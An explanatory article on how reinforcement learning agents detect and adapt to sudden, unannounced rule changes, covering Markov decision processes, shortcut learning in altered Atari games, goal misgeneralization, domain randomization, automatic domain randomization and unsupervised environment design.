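# Detecting and adapting to sudden rule changes in reinforcement learning

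## What a sudden rule change is, and what an agent must do about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) lists board games, video games, industrial heating and cooling, and plasma control in fusion research among the successes of reinforcement learning. Most reinforcement learning methods assume that the rules will stay the same after training. A sudden rule change breaks that assumption without the agent being told. For example, a key may stop opening its door, a motor may lose half its force, or a command may start to do something else.

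The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy maps what the agent has observed to the action it takes. The agent tries to learn the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

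In a made-up example, an agent walks repeatedly from an entrance to a goal through either corridor A, which is 10 cells long, or corridor B, which is 15. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Every move, successful or not, gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. Advancing one cell takes 1/0.9 moves on average, so a trip takes an average of 10/0.9 ≈ 11.1 moves through A and 15/0.9 ≈ 16.7 through B. The best policy is always to use A, and an agent that has learned this well has no reason to enter B again.

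All of that holds only while P and R stay the same. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), who introduced *NovGrid*, a test environment built on small grid worlds, write that most learning methods assume the random process behind the environment is the same in training and evaluation, but that nobody can guarantee this in most real settings.

Adding a time index to the transition and reward functions removes the assumption that they are fixed. For abrupt changes, *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) defines the transition function as P₀ up to time T₀, P₁ from then until T₁, and so on, and divides the reward function the same way. Between changes, the agent faces an ordinary MDP. An environment whose transition or reward probabilities change over time is nonstationary, and the step at which new rules take effect is a change point. A rule change is a lasting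 change in the environment's dynamics (its transition function), rewards, available actions or observations that the agent is not told about. Many papers call it a novelty.

The corridor agent could face one of two rule changes. In change 1, moves in A start to succeed only half the time. A trip through A then takes 10/0.5 = 20 moves, so B, still at 16.7, becomes the better route. In change 2, A stays as it was and B shortens to 8 cells. A trip through B would then take 8.9 moves, but an agent that always uses A never discovers this.

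### What can change

A rule change can alter the rewards or the transitions. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the state space or the action space can also change, though researchers consider this less often. The review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that studies with two changing elements mostly change transitions and rewards together, and that fewer studies change the action space or the observation function. There is therefore less evidence on how agents cope with a broken sensor or a rewired control panel than with a slippery floor.

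These kinds of change invalidate different parts of the agent's experience. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt with frozen weights, using only the history in their input. For these agents, adapting is almost entirely a matter of working out which old experience still holds.

| What changes | A corridor version | What goes stale |
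|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Each move in A costs two points | Old successes, which are now bad examples to follow |
| Dynamics | Moves in A succeed half the time | Records of what each action led to |
| Observations | A sensor reports B's entrance as A's | The cues that told the agent where it was |
| Actions | "Forward" and "back" swap | The meaning of every recorded action |

The borders between the rows are partly conventional. In *NovelGridworlds*, another grid-world test environment, Goel, Tatiya and colleagues class both a "turn left" command that turns the agent right and a new "jump" command as action changes. In MDP notation, the first changes P and only the second enlarges the action set. Balloch and colleagues hold the number of actions and the shape of the observations fixed and let only their effects vary. They also leave out changes to the reward function, which they regard as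 closer to continual and multitask learning. An agent's results on NovGrid's changes are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a change in what earns reward.

A second way to sort changes is by how they affect the length of the best solution. Balloch and colleagues call a change a barrier if the best solution gets longer, a shortcut if it gets shorter, and a delta if its length stays the same. This use of "shortcut" is unrelated to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that merely happened to go with success. Change 1 is a barrier because it lengthens the best trip from 11.1 moves to 16.7, and Change 2 is a shortcut.

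The labels are useful, but they describe how a change affects the best policy, and it may affect the agent's current policy differently. In the standard example of a delta, a door that used to open with the yellow key now needs the blue one. The task is as easy as before, but an agent that keeps fetching the yellow key fails every time.

Some changes don't affect the task, and the agent should ignore them. For example, Goel and colleagues scatter arrows or springs around a grid where the task is to craft something else. Balloch warns that such changes can disrupt methods that detect any difference in the environment without checking whether it matters.

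One way to detect a rule change is to test whether the optimal Q-function has changed. This function gives the expected return from taking a certain action in a certain state and acting optimally from then on. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests this function because it determines the best policy. Changes in transitions and rewards affect it, but some other sources of variation in the recorded data do not.

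Even this filter lets harmless changes through. Suppose moves in A succeed 80% of the time instead of 90%. The trip lengthens to 12.5 moves and the Q-value of choosing A shifts, but A is still the right choice, as it is at any success rate above 60%. An agent that abandoned its policy after every real change would often discard a good one.

### Timing, permanence and one-off anomalies

Changes also differ in when they happen. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* separates changes between episodes (single runs of the task, such as one trip to the goal) from changes within an episode. It also separates abrupt change from smooth drift, with the caveat that when time is discrete, even smooth drift can look abrupt from one step to the next. The distinction still matters because a corridor that drifts calls for steady tracking, while a sudden switch has to be detected.

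An experimenter can set up a rule change in ways that make it much easier for the agent than it looks. Run and Ding point out that if the agent gets a clear description of the new task, the test mainly measures whether it can follow a description. If the experimenter wipes the agent's history at the change point, the test measures how fast it learns a task from scratch. The problem is hard when old and new experience are both in memory and the agent has to work out which still applies.

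Some rule changes are permanent, while others alternate, as when a road floods every spring. When an old rule returns, the experience the agent gathered under it becomes valid again. Quick forgetting suits an abrupt, permanent change, but an agent whose world alternates between two sets of rules does better to keep a separate record of each.

A lasting change is also different from a one-off anomaly. Balloch and colleagues explain that outlier detection assumes a correct distribution and treats the points outside it as aberrations, whereas a novelty changes the distribution itself. The two can look identical at first. When nothing has changed, the corridor agent fails three times in a row at some cell about once in 100 trips through A. After change 1, such runs happen more than once per trip on average. A single run of failures isn't enough to show that the rule has changed, but several in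 one afternoon are hard to explain under the old rule. The agent therefore needs repeated evidence, and it keeps performing poorly under the old policy while it gathers it.

### Changes that present behaviour would not reveal

Run and Ding propose that every study state what changes in its setting, in what temporal pattern, and how observable the change is. For example, an unannounced reward switch is "reward/abrupt/partial", where "partial" means that the change shows up only after several interactions. This scheme is sensible and much more informative than the bare word "nonstationary". But whether a change is observable depends on the agent's policy as well as on the environment. Both corridor changes would naturally be labeled "dynamics/abrupt/partial", yet an agent that always uses A would meet change 1 on its next trip and might never meet change 2.

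In 1990, Richard Sutton ran the classic version of this comparison in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, testing three agents in small mazes. Each agent learned a world model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, and used it to practice between real moves. In the blocking experiment, Sutton gave the agents 1,000 steps to learn a short path, then closed it and opened a longer one. Over 50 runs, one agent earned almost no further reward, while the other two reliably found the new path after about 800 steps.

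In the shortcut experiment, the agents spent 3,000 steps on a long path before a shorter one opened. The long path stayed usable, and only one of the three agents found the shorter one. That agent received an exploration bonus, proportional to √n, for any action it had not tried in a given state for n steps, so its incentive to retry neglected actions grew over time. The bonus also slightly lowered the agent's rate of reward while the environment stayed the same.

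Before any change, a test trip through corridor B takes 5.6 extra moves. After change 2, using B saves 2.2 moves per trip, so it takes about two and a half later trips to make up for each wasted test trip. Testing B is therefore well worth the extra moves if B is likely to improve soon, but not if it never does.

Modern agents still have this problem. Balloch trained agents with eleven exploration methods in a maze where lava was fatal, then made the lava safe to cross. Some agents found the new route and others never did. One possible reason, he suggests, is that performance does not fall after this kind of change, so nothing pushes the agent to explore.

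### The four jobs

Research on novelty commonly divides the response into three tasks. Detection is recognising that a rule has changed. Characterization is working out what changed, for instance that moves fail only in A. Adaptation is changing the policy in response. Balloch notes that an agent can adapt without explicitly detecting or characterizing the change, as the corridor example shows. An agent that keeps a running average of recent trip times for each corridor, and takes the corridor with the lower average, will move to B after change 1 without detecting that a rule has changed. It will not respond to change 2, because its average for B is out of date and it has no reason to update that average.

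Retention, the fourth job, is keeping what the agent knew before. Whether it belongs on the list depends on what one thinks the agent is for. Balloch and colleagues use retention to distinguish novelty adaptation from continual learning. In continual learning, the agent trains on one task after another, usually with known boundaries between them, and researchers test it on the current task and all the earlier ones. In novelty adaptation, they test it on the old rules before the change and only on the new rules after it, so forgetting how to use the yellow key doesn't count against the agent.

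That is reasonable if the yellow key will never work again, but wasteful if it works again next week. Even after a permanent change, most old knowledge usually remains true. The agent that leaves A after change 1 still needs to know how to walk down B, and neural networks tend to lose this kind of knowledge when they train only on new data.

Four measures describe how well an agent detects and adapts to rule changes. Detection delay is the number of steps from when the agent could first have observed a change to when it raises an alarm. A false alarm is an alarm raised when no rule has changed. Performance drop is the fall in score from just before a change to just after it. Recovery time is the number of steps or episodes the agent needs after a change to reach a stated level of performance.

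In an early NovGrid experiment, Balloch and colleagues trained an agent with proximal policy optimization, a widely used learning algorithm, on a 6-by-6 grid with two keys and one door. After 500,000 steps, they switched which key opened the door, and the agent's reward fell sharply. The agent could adapt only by continuing to learn, and its reward took about 300,000 more steps to settle, at a lower level than before.

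The "stated level" in recovery time must be chosen carefully. After change 1, the corridor agent's trips lengthen from 11.1 moves to 20. The best route now takes 16.7, so even a perfect agent would never recover if the stated level were its old score. After change 2, an agent that stays in A takes 2.2 more moves per trip than it needs to, but its performance doesn't drop, it raises no false alarms, and its detection delay never starts to count because it never had a chance to observe the change.

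## Why a policy trained to mastery fails when a rule changes

In Atari's Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth until one side has 21 points. A deep Q-network (DQN), which learns from the screen to estimate the return of each action, can beat the game's built-in opponent by about 19 points. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested such an agent against an opponent that stood still whenever the ball was flying towards the agent. The agent lost by about 15 points, even though the change should, if anything, have made the game easier.

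Several things can go wrong in a case like this. The policy may depend on a cue that only stood in for the right one. The change may put the agent in situations it rarely met in training. Or the agent may repeat an action that has stopped working, because training never rewarded it for checking. All of these can strike before any relearning begins. (Loss of plasticity, in which long training leaves a network slower to learn from new data, is a separate problem that shows up later.)

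### A cue that always went with the right one

In ordinary Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues argue that agents learn to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

Suppose, in a simplified version, that the agent aims its paddle at height wx + (1 − w)z, where x is the height of the ball, z is the height of the opponent's paddle, and w is a learned weight. As long as z = x, every value of w gives the same aim and therefore the same reward, so the reward carries no information about w. Once the opponent freezes at height c, the agent's aim is off by (1 − w)|x − c|, which is zero if w = 1 and the full distance between the ball and the opponent's paddle if w = 0.

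This is shortcut learning, and more practice on the same game won't fix it, because the shortcut produces no errors to learn from. In the real game the two heights don't match exactly, so training favours the ball slightly, but evidently not enough. The form of the input matters too. Against the frozen opponent, an agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO) on raw pixels fell from 18 to −15, while a PPO agent that saw the objects with the background masked out fell only to 12.

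Shortcuts are hard to spot by looking inside the network. Blüml and colleagues point out that in Pong, importance maps, which show the parts of the screen that affect a network's choice, highlight the ball and both paddles. The agent therefore appears to attend to everything relevant, and only breaking the link between the cues reveals which one it relies on.

A policy can also learn the wrong goal this way. Suppose a lamp always hangs over the corridor agent's goal. During training, "go to the goal" and "go to the lamp" earn the same reward. If the lamp is then moved, the agent may take the shortest route to it and earn nothing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) formally defined this failure, in which an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. They trained agents on Procgen, a set of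 games with randomly generated levels meant to encourage general skills, and the agents still failed on slightly modified versions.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization, in which the policy acts incompetently in the new situation. The Pong agent's failure looks like capability misgeneralization, since it misses the ball. The distinction affects how to fix an agent, because if it uses a world model to plan towards the wrong goal, improving the model may only help it reach that goal faster.

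More varied training helped Langosco's agents distinguish the reward from its proxies. But variety doesn't always prevent goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still found it in grid worlds after training with domain randomization.

### States the policy has stopped visiting

An untrained agent moves randomly and visits states all over the environment. As its policy improves, it spends more of its time in the few states that lead to reward, and most of its learning updates come from those states. In the corridor example, an agent that has settled on A no longer enters B. Its network still outputs a value for every cell of B, but no recent experience has corrected those values. They can even drift, because continued training in A changes the weights that A and B share.

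Something similar may explain some odd results in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road and scores a point per crossing. Blüml and colleagues tested two variants in which all the cars are stationary. With the cars stopped at preset positions, PPO fell from 31 points to about 8, while another agent, IMPALA, rose from 33 to 35. With the cars parked at the edge, PPO rose to 39 and IMPALA fell to 11. Both variants should have been easy for agents that had learned a general rule about avoiding cars, and hard for agents that simply couldn't cope with stationary ones. Probably, stationary cars were new to all the agents, and how well each handled a particular arrangement was partly luck.

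Whether a state is new to an agent depends on how the agent represents the world. An agent that receives absolute screen coordinates has to learn the same response again at each location. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on 13 Atari games with object positions given either absolutely or relative to an anchor, usually the player. On altered games, the version with absolute positions lost 30% of its score, while the version with relative positions lost only 4%. This is encouraging, but the agents got object positions directly from the emulator's memory instead of having to find the objects on the screen.

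### Nothing in training rewards a check

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) turned an image-labelling task into a small reinforcement learning problem. The agent sees a picture of a garment and guesses its label. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right, which ends the episode. When DQN's first guess at a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess at every later step.

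Every fully observed MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Ghosh and colleagues tested DQN on a task in which an agent guesses a picture's label and can guess again after an error. An optimal policy gets the first guess right on the training pictures, so its training reward doesn't depend on what it would do after a wrong guess. They compared DQN with a version that guessed at random after a first error and another that worked down its list of likely labels. All three did equally well in training, but DQN did worst on new pictures.

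Suppose the training evidence makes a new picture 90% likely to be a shirt and 10% likely to be a coat. The policy loses a point for each wrong guess, and the episode ends when it guesses correctly or after 100 guesses. A policy that always guesses "shirt" loses 0.1 × 100 = 10 points on average, while one that switches to "coat" after one wrong guess loses only 0.1. A policy without memory can't switch, but it can vary its guesses at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, so it guesses "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25%. Its average loss is then 0.6 points.

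"Why Generalization in RL is Difficult: Epistemic POMDPs and Implicit Partial Observability" calls the underlying problem implicit partial observability. In its image-classification example, each picture determines its label, but limited training data leaves many possible labelings open, and the agent can't see which of them is true. Formally, each test episode begins by drawing an MDP, M, from P(M | D), where D is the training data. The full state is (M, s), but the agent observes only s. The best policy generally needs memory, because each failed action is evidence about M.

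To handle a rule change, a policy may also need actions that are never the best choice in any one candidate environment. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. Peeking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. Reading the map works every time in the training zoos, so the robot learns to read maps. If it misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, it would have done better to peek.

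Adding general randomness to the policy isn't a reliable fix, because the agent should act randomly only where its training leaves doubt about the right action. In one experiment, PPO with a bonus for random behaviour trained on just 50 maze levels. Its score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. Ghosh and colleagues propose LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalises each for departing from their combined policy. LEEP avoided this decline, and with 200 training levels it beat PPO on three of four Procgen games and matched it on the fourth.

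These tests used new levels of an unchanged game, so the argument needs another step to cover rule changes. In the formal model, M stays fixed for the whole episode. After millions of steps under one set of rules, an agent has very little doubt left about M, so even the ideal policy would have little reason to check it. To have a reason, the agent would need to assume that rules can change, and a fixed environment provides no evidence for that. In the corridor example, training removes whatever habit of checking the agent began with, because test trips through B never increase its reward while the rules stay fixed.

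### Making the game easier

Researchers tested trained game-playing agents on altered games well before the Pong experiment. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on standard Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and then scored it on altered versions with no further training. Their own system, Schema Networks, learned cause-and-effect rules and planned with them. It outscored A3C on every variation, although it averaged about zero on one of them. The comparison favored A3C, because its scores averaged only the best two of five training runs, while the Schema Networks scores averaged all five.

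In many such tests, the altered game may be harder, so a drop in score could reflect added difficulty rather than a bad policy. Blüml and colleagues tried to rule this out by using mostly simplifications, which they define as changes that leave human scores level or raise them. If a game gets easier for anyone who plays it as intended, added difficulty can't explain a lower score.

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced a toolkit for creating variations of Atari games. Because the games' source code is proprietary, the toolkit edits the console's working memory while the game runs. In Pong, it reads the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever that value is positive, which means the ball is heading for the agent, the toolkit holds the opponent still by overwriting its vertical position with the previous value. By 2025, the toolkit offered more than 224 variations across more than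 33 games.

The main agents learned from pixels: DQN, three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which spreads its data collection over many machines. They trained on the original games for 200 million frames. Blüml and colleagues then scored them over 30 episodes per variant, with no further learning. To compare games with different scoring, they used

performance change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

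where M and M′ are the agent's scores before and after the modification and R and R′ are those of random play. A value of −100% means that the agent has become no better than random.

The study also tested people recruited online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes for a score, and then played one variant for another 15. The paper gives the sample size as both 128 and 134. According to its appendix, 160 people finished the study and 128 remained after exclusions.

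Seven of the 15 games show the range of results:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
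| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist and notably worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where Blüml and colleagues suspect fatigue or routes that didn't work in the new maze. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the other pixel agents generally did worse.

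Agents that received objects instead of pixels were mostly unaffected by colour changes, but usually still failed when the gameplay changed. The best of them, SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees over object properties, lost about 20% of their performance overall. Object inputs prevent agents from relying on colour because they leave it out, but agents can still rely on other shortcuts.

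### How far the human comparison goes

The agents' performance does collapse, and for some games the diagnosis is convincing. Turning the boxer red doesn't change how to box, so a fall from 99 points to −1 shows that the policy depended on the colour. The comparison with people is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

The agents' weights were frozen, while the people could learn throughout their 15 minutes on the variant. The people were also beginners who might have improved with another 15 minutes of the original game, and the study had no group that kept playing it. The change was not always a surprise either, since the paper's sample instruction page for Freeway stated that all the cars had stopped.

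In Pong, DQN also had much more skill to lose than people did. Random play scores about −21, so people, at −15, had little room to fall and plenty to rise, while DQN, at 19, was close to the maximum. After the change, DQN scored roughly what people had scored all along. In seven of the 13 games where people improved, the gain is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores overlap.

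Some variants change where the points come from. Kangaroo players earn points for punching monkeys as well as for reaching the baby kangaroo, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents favour the punching. When the monkeys are removed, even a policy that had mastered punching loses those points. The drop in score therefore partly reflects the loss of a source of reward, which is different from a failure to handle a changed colour. That loss doesn't fully explain the drop, since people still scored plenty of points without the monkeys.

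The agents seem unlikely to have kept up even if they had been allowed to learn too. At Atari's 60 frames per second, 15 minutes is 54,000 frames, or 13,500 decisions for an agent that acts every fourth frame. The grid-world agent of Balloch and colleagues needed about 300,000 steps to settle after a far simpler change. So the human advantage is probably real, but much of it may come from faster relearning, which the study can't separate from having a better policy at the moment of the change.

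IMPALA's average score on the modified games stayed above that of expert human players, even though it lost more than half its performance on most of the 15 games in the human study. This is possible because it started so high in some games. In StarGunner, for instance, it scored about 167,000 against an expert's 10,250, and removing the mountains left it at about 171,000. An agent can lose much of its performance and still beat a person, so judging it requires both the size of the drop and the score after the change. The study doesn't establish which feature of IMPALA made it sturdier.

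Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a follow-up, *JAXtari*, which rebuilt Atari games from scratch so that researchers could edit the rules directly. They trained PPO on 15 of the games and tested it on modified versions without further learning. Its performance dropped on most of the modifications, including simplifications and changes that only swapped the images of objects. This supports the earlier finding but isn't an independent replication, because the two research groups overlap and are at the same university.

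Delfosse and colleagues also report that small differences in implementation, or even in random number generation, prevent policies from transferring directly between independently built simulators of the same game. They warn that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes a drop in performance hard to interpret, and they recommend reporting visual, dynamics and reward changes separately. The frozen Pong opponent is a fairly clean test by that standard. The Bank Heist variant is a poor one because it replaces two of the banks with police cars and also changes the reward for a robbery, even though every pixel agent tested on it scored zero.

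## Training over rule variants before deployment

The obvious way to keep a policy from failing after a rule change is to vary the rules during training, so that behavior that works under only one version no longer earns a high average reward.

In domain randomization, the designer lists what may vary and writes it as a parameter, θ, so that the transition function becomes P(s′ | s, a, θ). The designer then chooses a distribution p(θ) over the variants. Training runs as usual, except that each episode starts with a fresh draw of θ, which the agent usually doesn't see. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 18 simulated control tasks by scaling mass, joint damping, motor strength, friction and link length. In its "moderate" setting, mass ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 times its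 normal value and friction from 0.6 to 1.4 times.

The last step is to test how the agent handles unforeseen changes. For this, the designer has to keep some kinds of rule change out of training entirely, such as a change in corridor B or a swap of "forward" and "back". If training varied the success rate in corridor A between 0.5 and 0.9, a test at 0.73 only measures how well the agent learned the range it practised.

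If a designer draws θ only once per episode, the agent learns that the rules can differ between episodes but not that they can change during one. The designer can fix this by also varying when the rules change, for example by switching θ after a random number of steps.

### Average case, worst case and memory

Let U_θ(π) be the expected return of policy π under variant θ. Domain randomization maximises the average over variants:

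J_avg(π) = E_{θ∼p}[U_θ(π)].

A robust objective instead maximises the return under the worst variant in the allowed set Θ:

J_worst(π) = min_{θ∈Θ} U_θ(π).

Suppose the corridor agent may face either the original rules or change 1, and must pick a corridor without knowing which rules apply. The table gives the average moves per trip. Regret is the number of extra moves compared with the best corridor under those rules.

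| Policy | Original rules | Change 1 | Average at even odds | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 11.1 | 20 | 15.6 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Always B | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 5.6 |

The average-case objective selects A, and would do so for any probability of change 1 up to 62.5%. The worst-case objective selects B however unlikely change 1 is, because it ignores probabilities. Either choice is defensible, but the average-case choice depends on the accuracy of the designer's guess at p(θ), and the worst-case choice depends heavily on which variants the designer includes in Θ.

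All of this assumes a memoryless policy, which has to compromise because it sees the same entrance under both sets of rules. A policy whose memory carries over from trip to trip can behave differently under each. Once it knows which rules hold, it averages (11.1 + 16.7)/2 = 13.9 moves if both sets are equally likely, which is better than either row of the table. The first ten moves in A are usually enough to tell which rules hold, because about nine succeed under the original rules and about five after change 1. An agent that assumes change 1 whenever fewer than eight succeed will be wrong 5% to 7% of the time.

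Rapid motor adaptation and recurrent meta-learning are both ways of training a policy to use its memory like this.

### Letting the ranges grow

Someone still has to choose how widely each parameter varies. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) automated that choice. OpenAI trained policies entirely in simulation and then ran them on a real robotic hand, which in earlier work had required a great deal of manual tuning. Automatic domain randomization (ADR) widens the ranges as the policy improves:

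1. Each parameter starts with a range of zero width, at a value based on measurements of the physical robot.
2. In some of the runs, ADR picks one parameter at random and fixes it at the lower or upper end of its current range. It draws the others from their ranges and records how well the policy does.
3. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, ADR averages them. If the average reaches a high threshold, ADR moves that end outward by a fixed step. If the average is at or below a low threshold, ADR moves it inward.
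4. In the remaining runs, ADR draws every parameter from its range to generate training data.

The policy therefore meets a stronger or weaker version of some force only after it copes with the most extreme version so far.

OpenAI tested this on a simpler task, turning a block to 50 target positions in a row. It trained one policy with ADR and another with hand-set ranges, using the same training time and settings. In simulation they performed about equally, with the ADR policy averaging 40.5 successes and the other 42.5. On the real hand, over 10 trials each, the ADR policy averaged 13.3 and the other 2.7. A larger ADR run averaged 32.0, but it also trained for longer on more hardware, so its higher score can't be attributed to wider ranges alone.

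The same experiment contains an accidental rule change. OpenAI reran a policy that had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand in its earlier work. This time it averaged 4.0, presumably because the physical setup had changed.

On the Rubik's cube itself, the best policy completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in 2 of 10 trials when sensors built into the cube measured its face angles. With cameras alone, the policy never completed one.

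OpenAI also tested how the policy, which had memory, handled deliberate changes partway through a run with its weights frozen. In 10,000 simulated trials, OpenAI redrew all the physics parameters after the 10th and 30th flips of the cube. Flips took longer and failed more often at first, and then the policy recovered. When OpenAI instead disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the policy never quite matched its performance in trials where a joint had been broken from the start. OpenAI suggests that the memory may have "locked in" some conclusions by then, or that the policy had less time to learn about the broken joint.

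This is good evidence that a policy can adapt to an abrupt change without relearning. But the redrawn physics came from ranges the policy had trained on, so the experiment is stronger evidence about switching between familiar variants than about coping with a new one.

### Letting the training system design the variants

ADR moves the edges of a range but still samples at random inside it. In unsupervised environment design, the training system chooses which variants to generate. In the definition from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), the developer supplies an environment with free parameters, and the system sets them to produce a stream of training environments suited to the current policy. The parameters can change at every time step, so the definition covers changes in the middle of an episode.

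A generator that is rewarded whenever the agent does badly can succeed by making tasks that can't be done, which teach the agent nothing. The easiest way to defeat the corridor agent, for example, is to block both corridors. Dennis and colleagues found that a worst-case generator of this kind tends to produce mazes with unreachable goals.

Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent. The generator builds an environment, and both the agent under training (the protagonist) and a rival (the antagonist) attempt it several times. PAIRED estimates regret as

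regret ≈ (antagonist's best return) − (protagonist's average return).

The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this regret, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. If both corridors are blocked, the protagonist and antagonist both fail and the generator gets no reward. If the protagonist always uses A, the generator can impose change 1 and get a reward of 3.3 once the antagonist learns to use B. If the protagonist switches to always using B, the generator can restore the original rules and get 5.6. In theory, a memoryless protagonist would settle on using B for 37.5% of its trips, which limits its regret to 2.1 moves under either set of rules. Dennis and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind minimises the largest regret, provided the generator and antagonist respond optimally as a team. They also note that training several agents together may never reach an equilibrium.

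In their hardest tests, PAIRED agents solved 40% of trials in one hand-designed maze and 18% in another. Agents trained with domain randomization solved none in either, since randomly placed blocks almost never form a maze. The layouts were new, but walking and turning worked as they had in training, so the result is only weak evidence of how the agents would handle a change in what their actions do.

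*AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that PAIRED's generator has an incentive to help the antagonist succeed, although it is supposed to test both agents fairly. Later methods mostly drop the antagonist. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates random levels, scores how much the agent could still learn from each, and replays the high-scoring ones. ACCEL also makes small edits to these high-scoring levels.

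These methods aim to favour levels with high regret, but computing regret requires the best possible policy for each level, so they use substitutes. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) checked two common substitutes on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task. One rose slightly with the agent's success rate, and the other was so noisy that it often gave priority to levels the agent had already solved. The paper proposes scoring a level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on it. The score is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. Training on high-scoring levels beat PLR, ACCEL and domain randomization in four test environments.

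The choice of method looks less decisive in a broader comparison. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compares 14 methods for training five simulated four-legged robots on terrain that varies in eight features. Each robot was tested on four sets of levels, giving 20 comparisons. Plain domain randomization was never among the leading methods, and PAIRED was only once. A simple scheme similar in spirit to ADR was among them most often, in 13 of the 20. It makes a terrain harder once at least half the attempts on it succeed.

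Much of the benefit seems to come from starting with easy levels. On the Go1 robot, plain domain randomization solved 35% of the random test levels at a quarter of full difficulty. Limiting its training terrain to a tenth of full difficulty raised that to 62%, matching the success-driven scheme. But on types of terrain that no method had trained on, the success-driven scheme led by 46% to 39%.

### TAPE: the same controls under unseen rules

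Mass and friction vary along a scale, so a new value usually lies near a familiar one. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) tests changes with no such scale. It is based on one-dimensional cellular automata, which are rows of cells that typically hold 0 or 1 and all update at once. In the elementary kind, a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible patterns of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

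At each step the agent edits the row, and then the hidden rule updates it. Only the rule differs between training and test. Observations and actions keep the same form, so a fall in score can't be due to new graphics or controls. In principle, an agent that knew it was facing a cellular automaton could work out the whole rule from one update of a row containing all eight patterns.

Pan tested 14 agents. The table shows the share of tasks that five of them completed.

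| Agent | How it works | Trained rules | Held-out rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet-MPC | Plans with a learned world model | 79% | 13% |
| PEARL-DQN | Infers a hidden task variable from recent experience | 55% | 31% |
| DQN | Learns action values | 54% | 17% |
| PPO | Learns a policy directly | 41% | 10% |
| RL2-A2C | Adapts through a recurrent memory | 23% | 1% |

The planner's collapse makes sense, since a wrong model produces confidently wrong plans. Pan suggests that PEARL-DQN came out ahead because it infers which task it faces. That may be right, but RL2-A2C also adapts from experience, and it came last.

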